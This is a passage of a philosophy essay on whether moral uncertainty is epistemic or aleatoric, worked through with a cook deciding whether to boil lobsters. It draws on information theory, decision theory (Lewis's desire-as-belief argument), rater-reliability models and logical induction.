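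Väyrynen objects that contingent moral principles would lack authority. Suppose utilitarianism is false in our world but true in another world that is identical in every non-moral respect. Someone in our world must not push a person in front of a runaway trolley to save five others, while their exact counterpart in the other world must. The usual arguments for and against pushing seem equally good in both worlds. If the only relevant difference is which world a person lives in, it is unclear why anyone should care what morality requires in theirs. Hattiangadi compares contingent moral laws with contingent laws of nature, which need no deep explanation of why they hold in some worlds and not in others. Väyrynen accepts this about laws of nature, but replies that nobody has to choose which laws of nature to follow.

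This dispute matters less for the fourth cell than it might seem, because a principle can be contingent without being a matter of chance. In *Chance and the Structure of Modal Space*, Kment treats the chances at a given time as a measure over the possible worlds that match ours up to that time and never break our laws of nature. Our laws hold in all of those worlds, so they have a chance of 1 even if they could have been different. The same is probably true of pure moral principles. They are supposed to apply at all times, so in a world with different principles, different past actions would have been wrong, and that world's history would not fully match ours. Väyrynen describes Wayne and his counterpart as having landed in their worlds by a "modal lottery", but this is a metaphor, since there was no draw and there are no odds.

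Rosen's account of the weaker necessity supports a version of the argument that even contingentists could accept. *What is normative necessity* defines a claim as normatively necessary if it would have been true however the non-normative facts had turned out. The results of dice rolls, atomic decay and lobsters' travels are non-normative facts. If a basic moral principle would hold whatever those facts were, no such result could make it true or false. I think this version is the stronger one because it doesn't need the premise that moral principles are metaphysically necessary.

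### Morality by agreement

The revised argument fails for anyone who thinks that even the most basic moral norms depend on non-moral facts. Väyrynen mentions relativist, conventionalist and pragmatist views of this sort. Suppose right and wrong in a fishing town are whatever its people agree on, and next week they will vote on whether a lobster's pain counts morally. If there is a 0.6 chance that they vote yes, there is a 0.6 chance that a lobster's pain will count in that town next month.

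The townspeople's uncertainty is empirical, even though their question looks like a moral one whose answer depends on chance. They are uncertain about the result of a vote, which is a non-moral fact. Someone who accepted that agreement settles morality and knew how the vote would go would have no uncertainty left. The townspeople might also doubt whether agreement settles morality. That doubt would be moral, but the chance of a particular vote result is not the chance that the doubt is correct.

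### Necessary truths with a chance below 1

Salmon (2019), in *Impossible Odds*, argues that something impossible can have a positive chance. This contradicts the view, which Salmon reports almost all philosophers of probability accept, that necessary truths have a chance of 1. In one of Salmon's examples, a roulette wheel has 38 pockets, 11 of them with prime numbers, and tape covers all the labels. The ball has landed on 26, but nobody can see the number. The chance that the number under the tape is prime seems to be 11 in 38, or about 29 per cent, even though 26 could not possibly have been prime.

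The reasoning relies on the principle that anything a claim logically implies is at least as likely as the claim itself. If the winning number is prime, and this number (said while pointing at the tape) is the winning number, then this number is prime. So if there is a positive chance that the first two claims are both true, there is also a positive chance that "this number is prime" is true.

On the more usual view, the outcome was no longer a matter of chance once the ball had landed. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Supplement to Chance versus Randomness* explains that past events always have a chance of 1, even if they had a lower chance beforehand. The gambler's uncertainty is therefore epistemic, like that of someone looking at a covered coin. Salmon, who holds that chance is objective but also largely epistemic, uses "chance" more broadly than it is used in the argument about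 moral principles.

In one of Nolan's examples about the future, the chance at noon that it will rain in Berlin tomorrow is 0.8. Philosophers use "actually" in a technical sense, in which "actually, it will rain tomorrow" is true in every possible world if it rains tomorrow in this one. But an ideal scientist who knew the whole past and all the laws of nature would be no surer that it will actually rain than that it will rain. Nolan relies on the philosopher David Lewis's principle that such a scientist's credence should match the chance, and infers that the "actually" sentence has a chance of about 0.8, even though it is necessary if true.

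Another of Nolan's examples avoids the word "actually". An experimenter has 1,000 atoms of nitrogen-17, each with slightly more than a one-half chance of decaying within five seconds, and names whichever will decay next "Charlie". Suppose Charlie is atom 17. The chance that atom 17 will decay within five seconds is about 0.5, but the experimenter should be almost certain that Charlie will. Neither claim could be true without the other, because Charlie is atom 17, so Nolan concludes that two claims can have different chances even when they are equivalent in this way.

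If Salmon or Nolan is right, the premise about necessary truths is false as a general rule. But in all their examples, the chance comes from an ordinary event, such as a spin, a shower or a decay. A moral example can work the same way. Suppose a cook draws one of ten sealed cards, each with a moral principle on it, and three of the principles are true. The cook has a 0.3 chance of drawing a true one. If the card reads "a lobster's pain counts morally", Salmon's reasoning would give that principle a positive chance before the cook turned the card over. Reading the card removes all the uncertainty that came from the draw, but the cook may still wonder whether a lobster's pain counts.

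Salmon also attributes to Nolan, with some hesitation, the view that "26 is prime" has no chance at all, not even a chance of zero. Perhaps the same is true of basic moral principles. The premise would then be wrong about them, but the fourth cell would still be empty, because a claim with no chance doesn't have a chance between 0 and 1.

### Acts with chancy outcomes

Verdicts on particular acts are better candidates for aleatoric moral uncertainty than principles are, because they depend on what happens. Suppose it is wrong for a cook to send a live lobster by lorry if it dies on the way, and permissible if it survives. If one lobster in twenty dies, there is a 0.05 chance that sending this one is wrong. The cook's uncertainty about the verdict is then 0.29 bits, the same as the uncertainty about whether the lobster will survive.

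Many people would reject this way of judging the act and say that its rightness depends on the risk the cook took, which was 5 per cent whether or not the lobster lived. On that view, whether the act was right is settled when the lorry leaves. But even if its rightness does depend on the outcome, the cook's uncertainty is empirical, because the cook already knows which outcome would make the act wrong and is unsure only whether it will happen.

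The definition of moral uncertainty excludes both this case and the town's vote, because someone who knew every non-moral fact would know how each vote and each journey turned out. To fill the fourth cell in the strict sense, a random process would have to settle a moral question without settling any non-moral one. Contingentists accept that two worlds could differ only morally, so their view allows for such a process, but it doesn't imply that one exists or determine its odds.

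### Questions with no determinate answer

Some moral questions may have no determinate answer. Perhaps there is no exact number of boiled lobsters whose pain is as bad as one dog's broken leg, even though one lobster is clearly too few and a billion clearly too many. If so, this resembles noise, in that even someone who knew everything could not name the number. Unlike a die roll, though, it has no chance distribution behind it, and nothing gives 4,000 lobsters any particular chance of being the right number. Mellor (2000) similarly allows that ordinary contingent facts can be possible without having any chance, "zero or otherwise". The entropy formula needs probabilities, so it cannot measure this indeterminacy as aleatoric uncertainty. Calling it epistemic would be no better, since there is no number to discover.

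## Moral uncertainty as ignorance of which moral view is true

If there is a truth about whether a lobster's pain counts morally, a cook who doesn't know it lacks knowledge. The most direct way to represent this is to treat the truth as another unobserved quantity. The latent variable J, which represented whether the refrigeration worked in the lorry example, can also represent which moral view is correct. The cook gives each view a credence, and the entropy formula stays the same.

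### Adding moral hypotheses to the model

One way to build such a J is to describe each possible situation as a pair (w, v), where w is a factual world, covering the ordinary facts, and v is an evaluative world, covering what is good or bad given those facts. Stefánsson and Bradley (2016) use this construction in *Desire, Expectation, and Invariance*, taking it from earlier work by Bradley and List.

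Only two questions matter for the cook: whether lobsters feel pain, and whether their pain would count morally if they did. Suppose the cook has a credence of 0.6 that they do and 0.5 that it would, and treats the two claims as independent. Boiling a lobster alive is wrong only if both claims are true.

| Do lobsters feel pain? | Would their pain count? | Credence | Is boiling wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
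| Yes | Yes | 0.3 | Yes |
| Yes | No | 0.3 | No |
| No | Yes | 0.2 | No |
| No | No | 0.2 | No |

The cook's credence that boiling is wrong is 0.3, which gives an entropy of 0.881 bits. Someone who knew which row was correct would have no uncertainty left, so all of the cook's uncertainty is epistemic.

The model can also include chance. Suppose one lobster in twenty dies on the way, and there is nothing wrong with boiling a dead one. The cook's credence that boiling the next lobster will be wrong falls to 0.285, with an entropy of 0.862 bits. About 0.086 bits are aleatoric, because someone who knew the correct row still couldn't tell whether the lobster would arrive alive. The other 0.776 bits are epistemic and come from both the factual question and the moral one.

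Some artificial agents already use credences in moral theories. In *Reinforcement Learning Under Moral Uncertainty*, Ecoffet and Lehman (2020) trained agents on simple versions of the runaway-trolley dilemma. The agent's actions received scores under each moral theory, and each theory had a credence, with the credences adding up to one. They fixed the credences in advance. They suggested taking them from the designer's beliefs or a survey, and left open how an agent might revise them from experience.

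A credence taken from a survey may not express ignorance of a moral truth. *Accounting for Context* (Szabo and Modgil, 2026) uses credences to represent the proportion of people who endorse each theory, so a theory that half the population endorses gets 0.5. Someone who was certain that lobsters' pain matters morally could still report that half the population disagrees. The 0.5 would then describe the population's views, and that person would have no moral uncertainty about the question.

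Szabo and Modgil also lower a theory's credence where it is hard to apply. In their example, a firefighting robot can save either an unconscious patient or a store of insulin, which many diabetics will need if a military blockade continues. The robot has too little time and computing power to predict the blockade reliably, so they reduce the credence in utilitarianism for the option of saving the insulin. This may be a sensible way to choose what to save, but it would be a misleading measure of ignorance about morality. Even a robot that was certain of utilitarianism would not know how long the blockade will last. That uncertainty is empirical, so it belongs to the factual part of the two-part model.

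### How much of the uncertainty is moral

We can try to divide the cook's 0.881 bits between the two questions. Let Y be whether boiling is wrong, F whether lobsters feel pain, and M whether their pain would count. The chain rule gives:

I(Y; F, M) = I(Y; F) + I(Y; M | F)

The first term on the right is what the cook expects to gain from learning the fact. The second is what the cook then expects to gain from learning the moral answer.

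Suppose the cook first asks a biologist whether lobsters feel pain. If they don't, boiling them isn't wrong and no uncertainty remains. If they do, which has probability 0.6, the credence that boiling is wrong rises to 0.5 and one bit of uncertainty remains. On average, the biologist's answer removes 0.281 bits and leaves 0.600 bits of uncertainty about the moral question.

Suppose the cook could learn the moral answer first. If lobsters' pain wouldn't count, again no uncertainty remains. If it would, the credence that boiling is wrong rises to 0.6, which has an entropy of 0.971 bits. The probability of this second answer is 0.5, so on average 0.485 bits remain, and learning the moral answer removes 0.396 bits.

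| What the cook learns first | Factual share (bits) | Moral share (bits) | Total (bits) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whether lobsters feel pain | 0.281 | 0.600 | 0.881 |
| Whether their pain would count | 0.485 | 0.396 | 0.881 |

The moral share of the total is 68 per cent if the moral question is answered second and 45 per cent if it is answered first. Either answer removes 0.204 bits more uncertainty when it comes second, because each question matters only if the answer to the other is yes. Averaging the two orders assigns 0.383 bits to the factual question and 0.498 to the moral one, but nothing in the cook's beliefs favours the average over either order. The same effect occurs with two factual questions if the outcome depends on both.

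The definition of moral uncertainty favours taking the factual question first, because moral uncertainty is what would remain if one knew all the non-moral facts, here 0.600 bits. But a cook who could answer only one of the two questions would do better to choose the moral one, since answering it alone removes 0.396 bits, compared with 0.281 for the factual one.

These figures measure uncertainty about a verdict, not how much the verdict matters. The cook's entropy is 0.881 bits whether boiling a lobster would be a minor wrong or a terrible one. In an example from Sepielli, there is a 1-in-1000 chance that an asteroid will wipe out humanity, and a million-dollar device could deflect it. We should obviously build the device, even though the entropy of the asteroid question is only about 0.011 bits.

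A more detailed set of verdicts doesn't solve the problem. Suppose the cook splits the 0.5 credence that lobsters' pain would count into two equal parts, one for "as much as a dog's" and one for "as much as a human's". The entropy of how wrong boiling is rises to 1.181 bits. But it would rise by the same amount if the two options were "as much as a prawn's" and "very slightly more than a prawn's".

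The expected-loss measure in *Rethinking Aleatoric and Epistemic Uncertainty* takes stakes into account, but it requires a loss function, and the cook has no settled one. There is also more than one way to average over facts and values together. Dietrich and Jabarian (2022) show in *Decision under normative uncertainty* that different ways of maximising expected value can lead to different decisions.

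### Two theories or a hundred

A cook who is evenly split between two moral theories, one condemning boiling lobsters and the other permitting it, is like the learner with two opposite models. The dispute that Kirchhof and colleagues describe therefore applies to the cook too. The cook's epistemic uncertainty is very large if we measure how much the theories disagree, and very small if we count how many theories are left. We could also measure distance from the data, but we would first have to define a cook's moral data. Perhaps a cook who has thought hard about dogs and pigs, but never about invertebrates, is far from familiar cases.

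For survival forecasts, mutual information could distinguish a learner with two opposite models from one with many plausible models. This contrast disappears for moral theories, because most of them imply a yes-or-no verdict. A cook who divides their credence equally among a hundred theories, fifty of which imply that boiling is wrong, has a mutual information of one bit about the verdict, the same as the cook with two theories. The cooks differ in their uncertainty about which theory is true, which is one bit for the cook with two theories and log₂ 100, or about 6.64 bits, for the other.

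The extra 5.64 bits don't matter to a cook who only wants to know whether to boil lobsters, though they would matter to someone who wanted to know how to live. But uncertainty about which theory is true depends on how the theories are divided. Suppose the cook with two theories divides the one that condemns boiling into ten equally plausible versions, which agree about lobsters but differ about promises. The uncertainty about which theory is true rises from 1 bit to 2.66 bits, while the mutual information about boiling, which measures the theories' disagreement, stays at 1 bit. For a single verdict, disagreement is therefore the more stable measure.

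The two cases also differ in whether observation can end the uncertainty. The learner with two opposite models of survival can find out which is right by seeing one lobster arrive, but the cook cannot find out whether boiling a lobster is wrong by boiling one and watching what happens.

### Can a moral claim have a probability of one half?

The model assumes that moral claims are true or false, which non-cognitivists deny. It also assumes that exactly one of the listed hypotheses is true, although the cook may not have thought of the right one. Finally, it assumes that a claim such as "a lobster's pain would count" can have a probability like 0.5.

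Some people object that a moral claim has a probability of 1 if it is true and 0 if it is false. Sepielli shows that the reason for this objection depends on what one means by probability. If probabilities are chances, the problem is that necessary truths have a chance of 1, which is also why the fourth cell seemed empty. If they are frequencies, the problem is that basic moral claims are timeless and have no series of trials. If they are the credences a perfectly rational person could have, such a person would arguably be certain of the correct moral theory. If they measure how strongly the evidence supports a claim, there must be evidence that can support basic moral claims to different degrees. On one view there can't be any, because evidence works by ruling out possible worlds, and a necessary truth holds in all of them.

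This last difficulty affects the cook's table. If true moral principles are necessarily true, then the table describes something impossible either in the rows where lobsters' pain counts or in the rows where it doesn't. The table has to list the situations that the cook can't rule out, whether or not they are possible. Similarly, the diner adding up a restaurant bill has to consider totals that are in fact impossible.

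Sepielli thinks a theory of moral uncertainty needs more than the claim that the 0.5 is a degree of belief. One purpose of such a theory is to help decide whom to blame. Blame seems to depend on whether a person's confidence was reasonable, since a Nazi's great confidence in Nazi morality doesn't excuse what he did. Another purpose is to guide action. A cook who is certain that boiling is wrong reasons "boiling is wrong, so I shouldn't do it", without mentioning their own beliefs. Sepielli thinks it would be odd if a less certain cook had to reason about their own state of mind.

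Sepielli's alternative is what recent philosophers call epistemic probability. Someone who says "it will probably rain" expresses a credence without reporting it, just as someone who says "it will rain" expresses a belief. Whether it will rain doesn't depend on the speaker's belief, and according to Sepielli the truth of a claim about epistemic probability doesn't depend on the speaker's credence either.

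Moral arguments seem to change such probabilities. The doctrine of double effect says roughly that harm one intends is harder to justify than harm one merely foresees. This is one reason to think it wrong to push a person off a bridge to stop a runaway trolley. If the doctrine is false, it becomes more probable that one ought to push the person, though not certain, because there may be other reasons not to. Philosophers also tend to find simpler moral theories more plausible, other things being equal.

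These probabilities must be relative to some limited set of facts, since relative to all the facts every claim has a probability of 1 or 0. For a coin toss, we can leave out future events and details too small to see. It is harder to say what to leave out for a moral claim, because basic moral truths are neither future events nor details too small to see. Many philosophers also think that we can know these truths by reflection alone, in which case they might all seem equally accessible. Sepielli suggests, without developing the idea, that people gain moral knowledge through particular mechanisms, which make some moral truths less accessible than others.

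Arithmetic supports the suggestion. Anyone can work out by reflection whether 9 or 2,027 is prime, though 2,027 takes longer, and it is reasonable to be unsure until one has finished. But there is an agreed method for testing whether a number is prime, and so for finding out that someone's confidence was misplaced. The cook has no such method, so it is easier to defend the claim that the cook should be unsure than the claim that the cook's credence should be 0.5 and not 0.4.

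### The cost in severity

Bradley and Drechsler accept that cognitivism turns uncertainty about value into uncertainty about a kind of fact, but they think it also gives a person more to be uncertain about, because claims about value now need probabilities, and these claims are much harder to settle than most. They compare the move to sweeping dirt from under one part of a carpet to another, where it forms a bigger mound.

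Suppose a cook would pay up to £3 to avoid boiling a lobster alive. To apply the model, the cook must divide this precise attitude into how bad boiling would be on each moral view and how probable each view is. If the £3 is badness multiplied by probability, it could come from a 0.5 credence in a view on which boiling is as bad as losing £6, or from a 0.01 credence in a view on which it is as bad as losing £300. The cook may have no idea which description is closer. In Bradley and Drechsler's terms, the cook's mild uncertainty has become severe.

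The entropies then become less precise too. If the cook can only place the probability that lobsters' pain would count between 0.3 and 0.7, the probability that boiling is wrong is between 0.18 and 0.42. The total entropy is between 0.680 and 0.981 bits, and the part that would remain after learning whether lobsters feel pain is between 0.529 and 0.600 bits.

All this makes moral uncertainty harder to measure, but it is still epistemic. Uncertainty about the number of black balls in Ellsberg's urn is also severe, and it is plainly ignorance of a fact. The model may also only reveal a difficulty the cook already had. A cook who had to explain why the right limit was £3 and not £30 would soon face the same questions about how much a lobster's pain matters.

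Bradley and Drechsler don't present this drawback as a refutation. The alternative is to let the £3 itself reflect the cook's uncertainty, as part of how much the cook values sparing the lobster, without turning that uncertainty into a belief about moral facts. This works well as long as the cook can name a figure. If the cook can't, Bradley and Drechsler recommend using a set of possible valuations, so the alternative becomes imprecise as well.

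### Lewis's argument about desire and belief

Another objection comes from decision theory, which describes a person using two functions, one for how probable they think things are and another for how much they want them. On the Humean view of motivation, people act only when a desire moves them. *Desire as belief* (Lewis 1999, first published in 1988) defends this view against a case about hiring. A department must choose between Neiss, your affable old friend, and Meane, who is unpleasant but slightly better at philosophy. You vote for Meane because you believe that hiring Meane would be good. An anti-Humean says that a belief has moved you against your desires. Lewis replies that you also had a "cold" desire to hire the best candidate.

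Someone who treats moral uncertainty as uncertainty in belief might expect a rational person's desires to match their moral credences. On the simplest version of this idea, which Lewis calls the Desire-as-Belief thesis, a rational person wants something exactly as much as they believe it to be good. Lewis argued that the thesis conflicts with decision theory. Bradley and Drechsler give a short version of the argument, using the decision theory of Leonard Savage:

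1. Suppose every outcome is either good, with a value of 1, or bad, with a value of 0. Let A be an act and Å the claim that A would have a good outcome.
2. The expected value of A is 1 × P(Å) + 0 × (1 − P(Å)), which equals P(Å). So the person wants A exactly as much as they believe that A is good.
3. In Savage's theory, the probability of a state of the world doesn't depend on which act the person performs. Becoming sure that they will do A should therefore leave P(Å) unchanged.
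4. This must still be true after the person learns other things, including Q, the claim that A and Å are not both true.
5. But for someone who has learned Q, becoming sure of A means becoming sure that Å is false. P(Å) was above zero before and is zero afterwards, which contradicts step 3.

Suppose A is stunning the lobster before boiling it. The cook has a credence of 0.5 that they will stun it and 0.6 that stunning it is good, and treats the two as independent. A friend who knows both the cook's habits and the truth about lobsters then says, "It won't turn out both that you stun it and that stunning it is good." The cook had given that combination a probability of 0.3, so ruling it out lowers the credence that stunning is good from 0.6 to 0.3/0.7, or about 0.43. If the cook then becomes sure of stunning the lobster, that credence must fall to zero, but step 3 implies that it should stay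 at 0.43.

One could reply that step 3 is at fault, and that states of the world can't always be independent of acts once they include facts about which acts are good. Bradley and Drechsler mention this reply themselves, and note that some objections apply only to the version that uses Savage's theory.

Lewis worked instead with Richard Jeffrey's decision theory. According to *Desire Beyond Belief* (Hájek and Pettit 2004), his first proof used complicated algebra, and he offered a simpler one in 1996. The simpler proof assumes that learning that A is true doesn't change how much one desires it, a premise Stefánsson and Bradley call Invariance. Together with the Desire-as-Belief thesis, Invariance implies that A and Å are probabilistically independent. But evidence can destroy this independence. If the cook had instead learned that at least one of A and Å was true, the cook's credence in Å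 would have risen from 0.6 to 0.75, while the credence in Å given A would have stayed at 0.6.

Stefánsson and Bradley reject Invariance because it conflicts with Jeffrey's theory, which Lewis was using. On the usual interpretation, desirability in that theory measures how welcome the news of something would be. People who are almost certain to survive the day want very much to survive it, but the news that they will is worth little to them. As something becomes more certain, its desirability approaches that of no news.

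Lewis defended Invariance by imagining situations described fully enough to include a hypothesis about what is good. In one, pain is the only good thing and everyone is about to suffer terribly forever. Lewis would value this situation highly, because it is good according to its own hypothesis, while giving it almost no credence. The cook's model separates values from credences in the same way. Stefánsson and Bradley grant this separation but object that Lewis also needs situations whose descriptions include how good those situations themselves would be. Their pairs (w, v) contain claims about the value of ordinary facts but not about the value of claims about value. The thesis can be stated with these pairs alone, without Invariance.

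Philosophers disagree about how strong the argument is. Hájek and Pettit accept Lewis's results but think they don't apply if what is good depends partly on the person's state of mind. Å would then be a different claim after the person's beliefs changed, but the proofs assume that it stays the same. Campbell (2017), in *Against Lewis on 'Desire as Belief'*, argues that the proof depends on an assumption that Lewis's own principles show to be false. Byrne and Hájek (1997), in *David Hume, David Lewis, and decision theory*, suggest that an anti-Humean could adopt causal decision theory, which evaluates an act by what it would bring about and not by what it is evidence for. They also suggest that an anti-Humean could say the refutation applies only to extremely idealised agents.

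### Desire as expected goodness

Another problem with the Desire-as-Belief thesis is that it allows only two levels of value. Stefánsson and Bradley imagine two friends, Ann and Bob, who have fallen off a boat. You are almost certain that it would be good to save Ann, so according to the thesis, your desire to save her is close to 1. Saving both would be about twice as desirable, but the thesis can't represent this because a probability can't exceed 1.

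The reply in Broome (1991), *Desire, belief and expectation*, avoids this problem. It holds that a rational person desires something according to how much good they expect from it, not how probable they think it is that the thing is good. In Stefánsson and Bradley's notation:

V(A) = Σ i × P(Gᵢ | A)

V(A) is how much the person desires A, and Gᵢ is the claim that the world is good to degree i. Suppose a cook has a credence of 0.5 that stunning lobsters does any good, and thinks that if it does, each stunned lobster adds one unit of goodness. The probability that stunning is good is 0.5 whether the cook stuns one lobster or a dozen, so the Desire-as-Belief thesis implies that the cook should want to stun one as much as a dozen, even though the expected goodness is 0.5 units for one and 6 for a dozen.

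Broome argues that Humeans and anti-Humeans should both accept this view, and that neither needs to accept the Desire-as-Belief thesis. They can still disagree about whether people's desires ultimately determine what is good. Stefánsson and Bradley think the formula needs one repair, because Jeffrey's theory implies that the desirability of A changes once a person is sure of A, while the right-hand side of the formula seems to stay the same. They let the levels of goodness shift with the person's outlook, so that a situation can move from one level to another as the person learns more. With that change, the formula follows from Jeffrey's theory.

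Bradley and Drechsler conclude that their version of Lewis's argument supports neither cognitivism nor its rivals, because it uses claims about what is good without assuming that goodness is independent of what people desire. Å could mean that stunning the lobster is objectively good, or only that it would satisfy the cook's considered desires. Stefánsson and Bradley similarly argue that Lewis's original argument, if it worked, would be as much of a problem for people who think value depends on desire as for people who don't.

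Even if the argument were sound, moral uncertainty could still be epistemic. The argument is about how a rational person's desires must relate to their moral credences, which presupposes that they can have such credences. For example, a cook may be half convinced that a lobster's pain matters morally but have no matching desire to spare the lobster. If there is a truth about whether the pain matters, the cook still doesn't know it.

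## What could reduce moral uncertainty

A cook who doesn't know whether a lobster's pain counts morally lacks some knowledge, if there is a truth to know. But many machine learning researchers define epistemic uncertainty as uncertainty that more information would remove. By that definition, the cook's moral uncertainty is epistemic only if the cook can reduce it, such as by studying lobsters, asking other people or reading philosophy.

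### Facts about lobsters

Bayes' theorem, the standard rule for learning from an observation, multiplies the odds on a hypothesis by the probability of the observation if the hypothesis is true, divided by its probability if the hypothesis is false. Suppose the cook has even odds on whether lobsters' pain would matter morally, and a biologist finds that lobsters nurse an injured claw. This behavior is equally likely whether or not their pain would matter morally, so the odds stay even. More experiments on lobsters would not change them either.

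The cook is in the same position as the learner in Young's two-input problem, whose training data look the same whatever the hidden bit is. Young proves that such data never reduce the mutual information between the hidden variable and the outcome, and can increase it. For the cook, learning whether lobsters feel pain lowers the total uncertainty about whether boiling is wrong, but increases the average amount that learning the moral answer would remove, from 0.396 to 0.600 bits.

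Young's problem stops resembling the lobster question when the learner looks elsewhere for data. In that problem, a single label from the other input reveals the hidden bit. Everyone who understands the problem agrees on what that label would mean, because the problem specifies how labels depend on the bit. No observation has such an agreed meaning for the lobster question. In Young's terms, nobody can name an acquisition class (a set of plans for gathering observations) that would bring the moral part of the uncertainty to zero. Such a class might exist, but we can't assume that it does.

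### Other people's moral judgments

People's moral judgments could serve as the missing labels, but only if people tend to get moral questions right. Suppose ten people each have a 60 per cent chance of answering correctly, whichever answer is correct, and make their mistakes independently. Seven tell the cook that a lobster's pain counts, and three say it doesn't. Each yes multiplies the odds that the pain counts by 0.6/0.4, or 1.5, and each no divides them by 1.5. Three of the yeses cancel the three noes, and the other four raise even odds to 1.5⁴, or about 5.06 to 1, a credence of 0.835.

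| Reliability of each person | Credence that the pain counts | Remaining uncertainty (bits) |
|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 0.165 | 0.646 |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 1 |
| 0.6 | 0.835 | 0.646 |
| 0.7 | 0.967 | 0.207 |

If people are right only as often as a coin flip, the survey provides no evidence. If they are right only 40 per cent of the time, the cook should side with the minority.

A firm that pays people to tell lobsters from crayfish in photographs can measure their reliability by including some animals that a zoologist has already identified. There are no such verified answers to the question of whether these animals' pain matters morally, and identifying every animal correctly wouldn't show that someone is a good judge of that question.

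Researchers can estimate raters' reliability without an answer key by comparing the raters with one another. Bonald and Combes (2016), in *A Minimax Optimal Algorithm for Crowdsourcing*, show how to do this when at least three raters are informative and all raters err independently. They describe each rater by a number θ between −1 and 1, where the chance of a correct answer is (1 + θ)/2, so a reliability of 0.6 means that θ is 0.2. The correlation between two raters' answers is the product of their θs, and the correlations among three raters determine the square of each θ.

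The square doesn't show whether θ is positive or negative. Two raters with a reliability of 0.6 agree 52 per cent of the time, but so do two raters with a reliability of 0.4. To rule out the second case, Bonald and Combes assume that the average θ is positive, meaning that raters are on the whole better than chance. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) relies on a similar assumption when it combines labels from several people. It allows for mistakes but assumes that the labels are biased toward the truth.

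It is sensible to assume that people looking at crayfish are right more often than not, but in the moral case that assumption is in doubt. A cook who thought reliabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 equally likely would learn nothing from the seven-to-three split, because the two possibilities would cancel out.

Strong agreement among raters doesn't show that they are right. *Humanly Certifying Superhuman Classifiers* (2021) proves that the rate of agreement among raters sets an upper limit on their average accuracy, as long as one rater being right never makes another less likely to be right. If ten raters agree with each other 52 per cent of the time, the limit is about 75 per cent. If they always agree, the limit is 100 per cent, but they could still all be wrong.

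Moral questions that now seem settled, such as whether slavery is wrong, could perhaps be used to test moral judgment. But the accepted answers are themselves moral judgments, and people in other centuries would have given different ones. Sherman (2014), in *Moral Disagreement and Epistemic Advantages*, discusses a suggestion by Killoren that most of the competent judges in history probably found slavery acceptable. Sherman has doubts about this, partly because the opinions that survive tend to be those of the powerful.

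Sherman is replying to the philosopher Sarah McGrath, who argued in 2008 that we cannot identify moral experts because there is no uncontroversial "independent check" on who gets moral questions right. Sherman answers that we can still have reasons to distrust particular people. Financial interests distort judgment on other subjects, so they probably distort moral judgment too. McGrath later accepted that abolitionists had good reason to discount the intuitions of people with money in the slave trade. The cook could likewise give less weight to the opinion of someone who sells lobsters. But this only shows which judges are more reliable than others, and even the best might be right less than half the time.

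The calculation for the ten people also depends on their mistakes being independent. If five of the seven who said yes are repeating what one teacher told them, their five answers count as one. The split is then three to three, and the credence stays at 0.5. If instead the three who said no are repeating what one teacher told them, the split is seven to one and the credence rises to about 0.92.

Larger surveys have the same weakness. According to Condorcet's jury theorem, if voters are independent and each is more likely to be right than wrong, the probability that the majority is right approaches 1 as the number of voters grows. A majority of 101 voters would be right about 98 per cent of the time if each had a 0.6 probability of being right, but wrong about 98 per cent of the time if that probability were 0.4. Steingrüber and Baum (2025), in *Justifications for Democratizing AI Alignment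 and Their Prospects*, point out that real voters almost never meet the theorem's conditions. Weaker conditions can be enough, but someone would have to show that voters on a moral question meet them. The theorem also assumes that there is an objective fact for voters to be right about.

### Argument and reflection

People also change their minds about morality without observing anything new. A cook who would never boil a dog might try to say what makes a lobster different, fail to find a good answer, and become less sure that boiling lobsters is acceptable.

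Thinking can also reduce uncertainty about mathematics. *Logical Induction* (Garrabrant, Benson-Tilsen et al., 2016) gives the example of a computer running a known program. If the output depends on a coin toss that nobody saw, someone has to look at the coin. But if the program works out whether the 87,653rd digit of π is even, a person can reduce their uncertainty just by thinking for longer.

Ordinary probability theory cannot represent uncertainty about the digit. Under its rules, a claim must be at least as probable as any claim that implies it. If the digit is a 7, then "1 + 1 = 2" implies that it is, because a necessary truth follows from anything. Someone who is certain that 1 + 1 = 2 must therefore be certain that the digit is a 7. Basic moral truths raise the same problem if they hold in every possible situation. A perfect Bayesian who considered only possible situations would then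 be certain of the correct moral theory before hearing any argument for it. The cook's table of facts and moral views avoided this by including rows that may be impossible, but it has no rule for how an argument should shift credence between rows.

Garrabrant and colleagues offer a partial solution for mathematics. Their algorithm, called a logical inductor, assigns probabilities to mathematical claims and revises them while a slower process proves theorems one at a time. It treats each probability as the price of a share that pays $1 if the claim is true and nothing if it is false, so a share in a claim with a probability of 0.5 costs 50 cents. Roughly, the algorithm must set prices so that no trader who risks a limited amount and uses an efficiently computable strategy can make unlimited profits.

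Many properties of good reasoning follow from this one requirement. If the distant digits of π are hard to predict, the algorithm learns to give each a probability of about 0.1 of being a 7. It also learns to predict patterns in theorems before the slower process proves them, and its probabilities become logically consistent in the limit. Garrabrant and colleagues call their account "theoretically interesting but ultimately impractical". The algorithm wastes computing power and can't direct its computation toward particular questions, and its guarantees concern the long run.

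This work shows how a reasoner could revise a credence in a necessary truth just by thinking. The result applies only partly to ethics, because the algorithm learns from a process that proves theorems, and there is no generally accepted process for proving moral claims. A cook who already accepts that it is wrong to cause pain for trivial reasons can still use logic to work out whether this principle forbids boiling lobsters. That reduces the cook's uncertainty about what the principle implies, but not about whether it is true.

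McGrath has also compared moral truths with mathematical ones. In *Moral Knowledge*, a review of McGrath's 2019 book of the same name, Phillips (2020) describes a possible objection that the book considers. Many people now find it obvious that slavery is unjust, just as they find it obvious that 1 + 1 = 2. But countless people who fully understood the claim about slavery would once have found it obviously false, and that is unlikely ever to have been true of 1 + 1 = 2. Phillips thinks other moral claims are better candidates for being self-evident, such as the claim that if an action causes pain, that is a reason not to do it. If this claim covers lobsters, it answers part of the cook's question, but it leaves open how much the pain matters compared with a customer's dinner.

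Philosophers often describe moral reflection as a search for reflective equilibrium, in which a person's principles and their judgments about cases fit together. Vallinder (2018), in *Bayesian Variations*, argues that a Bayesian account of this search must allow for "awareness growth", or becoming aware of possibilities one had never considered. Rationality constrains such changes much less than it constrains ordinary updating on evidence. Awareness growth can also increase uncertainty. A cook who is evenly split between two moral views has one bit of uncertainty about which is right. If the cook then thinks of a third, equally plausible view, the uncertainty rises to about 1.58 bits.

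McGrath objects that reaching reflective equilibrium doesn't guarantee that a person's moral views are justified. Someone who starts from the considered judgment that we must occasionally kill at random could make all their other views fit it. Phillips suggests applying the method to communities instead of individuals, but admits that a community could also start from mistaken judgments.

### What moral information is worth

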